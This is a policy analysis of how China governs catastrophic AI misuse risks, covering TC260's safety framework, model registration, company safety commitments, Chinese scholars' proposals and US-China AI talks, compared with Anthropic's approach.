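A government can rely on companies to test models and report misuse while keeping the final decision for itself. China is better placed than most to do this, because developers must register many AI models with its regulators before offering them to the public. So far, the regulators do not appear to check whether those models could help someone make weapons of mass destruction. If they did, China would be doing at home roughly what Chinese critics of company-led frameworks want done internationally.

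### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The most relevant Chinese text is the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, a standards committee under China's internet regulator (the Cyberspace Administration of China), has issued a new version every September since 2024.

*How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) reports that TC260 warned in version 2.0 (September 2025) of losing control over knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. TC260 was concerned that terrorists could obtain this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Its remedies included keeping sensitive data on these weapons out of a model's training.

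For open-weight models, leaving dangerous material out of the training data has an advantage over Anthropic's classifiers. Someone who downloads a model can remove its refusals fairly easily, but has more trouble adding knowledge it never had. However, this remedy does little about the retrieval that worried TC260, because a model can look up what its developer left out. A poisoner also needs a good deal of ordinary chemistry, which no developer would omit. And an instruction about training data leaves open what a developer should do if the finished model is still dangerous, which a capability threshold is meant to settle.

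TC260 released version 3.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September 2026. Research institutes and companies helped write it under the Cyberspace Administration's guidance, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). A column in the South Korean outlet OhmyNews says the framework includes all the catastrophic risks American legislators worry about, along with many they don't, such as threats to ideological security. The column also describes a five-level system for grading risk.

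In its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), TC260 commits to studying common norms for catastrophic AI risks, though it calls promoting innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). It also complains that vendors of closed models design the safeguards alone, under rules that are opaque to users and hard for outsiders to audit. This complaint is closer to the accountability objection than anything Chinese diplomats have said, and it fairly describes Anthropic's biology classifiers.

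TC260 lists this as a technical weakness and does not conclude that governments should design the safeguards. It also says that users can remove an open-source model's safeguards and that nobody can repair every copy. This second criticism shows even-handedness, since the leading open-weight developers are largely Chinese and it therefore applies mostly to China's own industry.

### Whether the framework binds anyone

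The framework is guidance, so a developer that ignores it breaks no law. Wen Yuheng, who teaches AI law at the China University of Political Science and Law, argues that it still has some force because regulators can use it as a yardstick when supervising companies, according to 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). Chinese regulators have wide discretion, so companies have good reason to take it seriously.

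Sheehan and Singer compare China's framework to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from America's standards agency, but expect China to turn its version into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version came out, TC260 had drafted a list of the technical standards needed to carry it out. Ten days after version 2.0, it invited organisations to help write a standard for grading risks. However, Sheehan and Singer report only standards on labelling AI-generated content as already in force, and they don't mention one on weapons.

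China has binding rules on releasing models. Under measures in force since August 2023, companies must register public-facing models that could sway public opinion or mobilise people, and pass a security assessment first. Zhang and colleagues explain that a national standard from April 2025 sets out what to test. Its 31 categories of risk cover content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and reliability. A draft from February 2024 told developers to pay attention to models that could help make biological or chemical weapons, but the required tests do not cover such capabilities.

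A Chinese developer has to show that its chatbot upholds "core socialist values", but doesn't have to show that the chatbot wouldn't help a novice make a pathogen. This matches Sheehan and Singer's judgment that the desire to control political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far.

Wang Zhiwei, of the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, acknowledged part of the gap when version 3.0 came out, saying that China still needed routine specialist testing of models' safety guardrails, according to 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026).

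### What Chinese companies have promised

In December 2024 a state-backed industry alliance organised the signing of the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. Seventeen companies signed, among them DeepSeek, Alibaba, ByteDance and Baidu. The companies promised to assess a model's safety before releasing it, to keep testing it afterwards, including by red teaming, and to fix vulnerabilities promptly. These promises resemble parts of an American company's framework, but they set no threshold for weapons-related capabilities.

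In July 2025, the China AI Safety and Development Association convened a session at the World AI Conference where companies updated the commitments. In the Tsinghua collection on misuse by non-state actors, Xiao Qian calls the association a network and presents it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes set up by Britain and other countries. The association published the new text, which five more companies signed. The signatories promised to strengthen their assessment of misuse "in frontier fields", which Zhang and colleagues read as a possible reference to catastrophic misuse. That reading may well be right, but a company could keep the promise without testing whether its models would help someone make a nerve agent.

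Li Qiang, the Beijing law professor, reports that 18 companies described a total of 43 safety practices under the commitments, including how they organise their safety teams, carry out red teaming and respond to emergencies. These descriptions give outsiders an idea of the companies' procedures but are less useful for judging a particular model, because outsiders would need its test results to do that.

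Zhang and colleagues cite a survey by Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, which found that only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for cyber attack and self-replication but has not released the findings. None of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published a safety framework either, so outsiders know less about how Chinese developers handle weapons risks than about how Anthropic does.

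China has its own model for such a framework, which the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit, and Concordia AI published in July 2025 for other developers to adopt. It has "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight as a model approaches them, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is "lowering barriers to acquiring and proliferating harmful biological agents". The framework lists existing tests of biological knowledge and laboratory skills that developers could use. This approach is very close to Anthropic's, and the two organizations are no more accountable to the rest of the world than Anthropic is.

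### A proposal to make company frameworks compulsory

Zhang and colleagues want Chinese regulators to require company safety frameworks, which the researchers call frontier safety policies. Four of the six work at Chinese universities. Their proposal shows that someone can want the state in charge and still want companies to write frameworks.

Zhang and colleagues start from China's four-phase system for handling emergencies: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. In February 2025 the government added AI to its national emergency plan, in a list of areas to monitor that also includes earthquakes and infectious diseases. They argue that company frameworks suit the first two phases, because thresholds agreed in advance prepare a developer for a dangerous model and repeated testing gives early warning of one, much as seismic monitoring does for earthquakes.

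Their proposal would also require a developer to adopt a safety framework and pass tests for catastrophic risks, perhaps the Shanghai laboratory's set, before its model could be registered. The framework would set several thresholds above the model's present abilities and state which safeguards the developer would add at each. Regulators could let companies choose their own thresholds, as California does, or set them centrally.

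The choice between these options matters more than Zhang and colleagues suggest by treating them evenly. If companies chose the thresholds, they would have much the same authority under Chinese law that critics object to in America, although a regulator could still refuse to register the model. If the regulator chose them, it would need staff who could judge how much a model helps a novice, which nobody can yet measure well.

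The paper also acknowledges that governments tend to write rigid requirements and that companies that audit themselves may conceal or under-report what they find. Its proposal combines government requirements with company self-audits. The paper accepts that thresholds work poorly for dangers nobody has foreseen. Even so, the proposal would deal with the largest gap in Chinese practice without needing a treaty or American consent.

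### Where Chinese scholars differ

Xiao Qian's advice on releasing models is close to Anthropic's approach because it effectively sets a capability threshold. She thinks the argument over open and closed models is too simple, and would rather ask which capabilities developers can safely release. In her view, they could openly release general reasoning and programming help, but should restrict a model once it has proven capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. She also suggests releasing models in stages and delaying publication of their files until safety research has matured.

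Qi Haotian writes that effective governance cannot rely only on commitments between states, because models, data, cloud services and skilled people move across borders and between the public and private sectors. He would also involve companies, research institutions and international organisations, and cites global public health, where networks of laboratories, governments and private firms give early warning of disease.

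Qi also argues that an AI tool for designing biological agents becomes highly dangerous only when combined with other failings, such as poorly supervised laboratories and materials sold across borders. A company's threshold covers only the tool, and governments have to deal with the laboratories and materials, so his argument leaves a role for both companies and governments.

Qi recommends that China and the United States take small practical steps before any ambitious agreement. Developers in both countries could adopt the same basic safeguards, such as blocking answers that contain dangerous chemical or biological information, while regulators and researchers hold limited exchanges.

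Zheng Lefeng gives governments a larger role. He wants UN discussions to establish their "core responsibility" for preventing misuse and the spread of dangerous AI. But he would begin with the United States and China, whose governments held one round of AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 before the process stalled. His precedent for cooperation between them is their November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over nuclear weapons, though he admits that it was mostly symbolic. He would also use the new UN panel and dialogue to put misuse by non-state actors on the agenda.

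Li Qiang summarises China's existing division of work as government supervision, company responsibility, industry self-discipline and public oversight. Companies check what users report and deal with it jointly with the authorities. He would restrict the deployment of high-risk models and subject all large models to both internal review and outside regulation. His examples of company practice, such as Tencent's stricter entry rules for apps and simulated attacks at Douyin (the Chinese version of TikTok), mostly target false information and illegal content, and none concerns weapons.

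None of the four wants companies out of the process. These scholars separate states from companies less sharply than the diplomats' phrases about the UN might suggest. They disagree mainly about how much governments can achieve by dealing with each other.

### The dialogue with Washington

In September 2026 the Chinese government also took up the bilateral route that Zheng recommends. On the 25th, after Xi's summit with President Donald Trump, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's statement the next day used the plainer name "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

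The talks fit the Chinese view that governments should take the lead, but they fit less well with Fu Cong's objection to a small number of countries determining how the world governs AI, since only two countries are taking part.

Chinese officials could reply that they call the UN the "main" channel, which leaves room for others, and that two governments can reasonably discuss dangers they both create. This is a good reply as long as the talks produce only a hotline or shared information. If the two governments agree on limits on what models may do and then present them to everyone else as settled, China will have done what it accuses others of doing. The OhmyNews columnist writes that the two countries have reached the stage of designing safety indicators and verification procedures. If so, other governments will want to see drafts fairly soon.

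### China as a regulator that uses companies

Chinese officials may object to companies having final authority but not to governments using them to carry out the work, as governments already use banks to screen for terrorist money. On this reading, China's practice is consistent with its objections.

There is good evidence that Chinese regulators want companies to manage safety under government supervision. According to 央广网, version 3.0 of the framework gives companies the "main responsibility" (企业主责) for safety, from design to withdrawal, while the government makes rules and monitors. It also quotes Li Yangchun, from a state institute that helped write the framework, describing a mix of companies' own assessments, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The registration system lets officials refuse a model. In September 2026, Fu likewise demanded that tech giants accept legal regulation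 and public oversight.

If this reading is right, letting Alibaba test its own models is consistent with objecting that Anthropic decides alone. An official would use Alibaba's tests as evidence, whereas Anthropic would use its own tests to decide for itself.

The arrangement is incomplete for weapons of mass destruction. The official assessment does not test for them, the framework is voluntary, and companies face no penalty for breaking their commitments. For now, Chinese developers largely decide for themselves whether their models give too much help with a pathogen, and they seldom publish their reasons. Regulators could intervene if they learned of a problem, but the present rules do not ensure that they would. The reading therefore describes China's general method of regulation well, but China has mostly yet to apply that method to these weapons.

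Open-weight models make the gap more serious because nobody can recall them after release. Zhang and colleagues cite an article in the journal Science, with contributors from DeepSeek and Alibaba, that describes exemptions for open-source models as built into Chinese regulation.

### China's interest in the UN route

A less generous reading is that China prefers the UN out of self-interest. China has a veto in the Security Council and many supporters in the General Assembly, and it can delay rules it dislikes in bodies that work by consensus. Calling for universal rules also makes American ones, such as controls on advanced chips, look like the private project of a few rich countries, and may give other governments a reason to wait before adopting them.

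Some passages in version 3.0 support this. TC260 lists supply chain disruption as a safety risk and blames "individual countries" that use technological monopolies and export controls to hold others back. Export controls can make AI less reliable, for instance if a hospital can no longer get parts or software updates. But TC260 is also making a diplomatic argument when it lists them beside data poisoning and faulty algorithms. In its principle on international cooperation, TC260 singles out the World AI Cooperation Organization, China's own project, and does not mention the UN.

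Guo Jiakun of the foreign ministry also cited the framework in his reply to the American warnings, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

China's conduct at the UN in 2025 supports the same conclusion. Sheehan and Singer note that China used that September's meetings to launch an initiative encouraging other countries to spread AI through their economies as it does. They think China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework mainly for a domestic audience, and that the document did not lay the groundwork for any particular international agreement. If China's main purpose were to get states to control AI's contribution to biological weapons, it would probably have proposed something more specific by now.

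Calling for UN leadership also carries little risk for China as long as the United States rejects it. China can ask for a global system without letting foreign inspectors into DeepSeek, because the United States will block the system first. The Chinese offer may be sincere, but nobody has tested it.

Some evidence also counts against the cynical reading. The BWC verification mechanism that China wants would bring inspectors to its own laboratories as well as American ones. And if version 2.0 was mainly for Chinese readers, as Sheehan and Singer argue, its warnings about terrorists and weapons are harder to dismiss as propaganda for foreigners. The two readings are also compatible, because a government can sincerely believe that states should control dangerous technology and also notice that it would gain influence if they did. This combination seems the most likely account of China's position,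 although no public document establishes what its leaders want.

### What a motive can and cannot show

Even if the cynical reading were entirely correct, the objections would still need an answer. A ferry company that demands a safety inspection of a new bridge may only want to keep its passengers, but an engineer would still have to examine the bridge to find out whether it was safe. Similarly, whether Anthropic is accountable to anyone outside the company depends on its policies and the law, not on which country's diplomat raised the question.

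The same reasoning applies to the companies. Anthropic benefits commercially when it judges a model safe to release, and it might benefit if regulation burdened its competitors. But neither interest shows that its biology tests are wrong or that its proposals for international agreements are bad.

Motives matter when someone asks to be trusted. A developer's interest in the result is a good reason for caution when it reports that a test found no danger and nobody else can repeat the test. So are a government's interests when it promises to support inspections later. Knowing a government's motives also helps readers interpret vague language. "Main channel" could mean a treaty with inspectors or an annual conference, and a reader who knows what China gains from each can better guess which it would accept.

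China's failure to test for these dangers at home does not make its objections wrong, but it does provide some evidence of how hard testing by a UN body would be. Few governments have more power over their technology companies than China's, and after three versions of its framework it still had no compulsory test of whether a model helps with biological weapons. A UN body with less money and no power to refuse a model would probably find it harder to introduce one.

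Chinese regulators could make their country's case more convincing by adding tests for biological and chemical capabilities to the assessment developers already have to pass, and by publishing enough of the results for foreigners to check.
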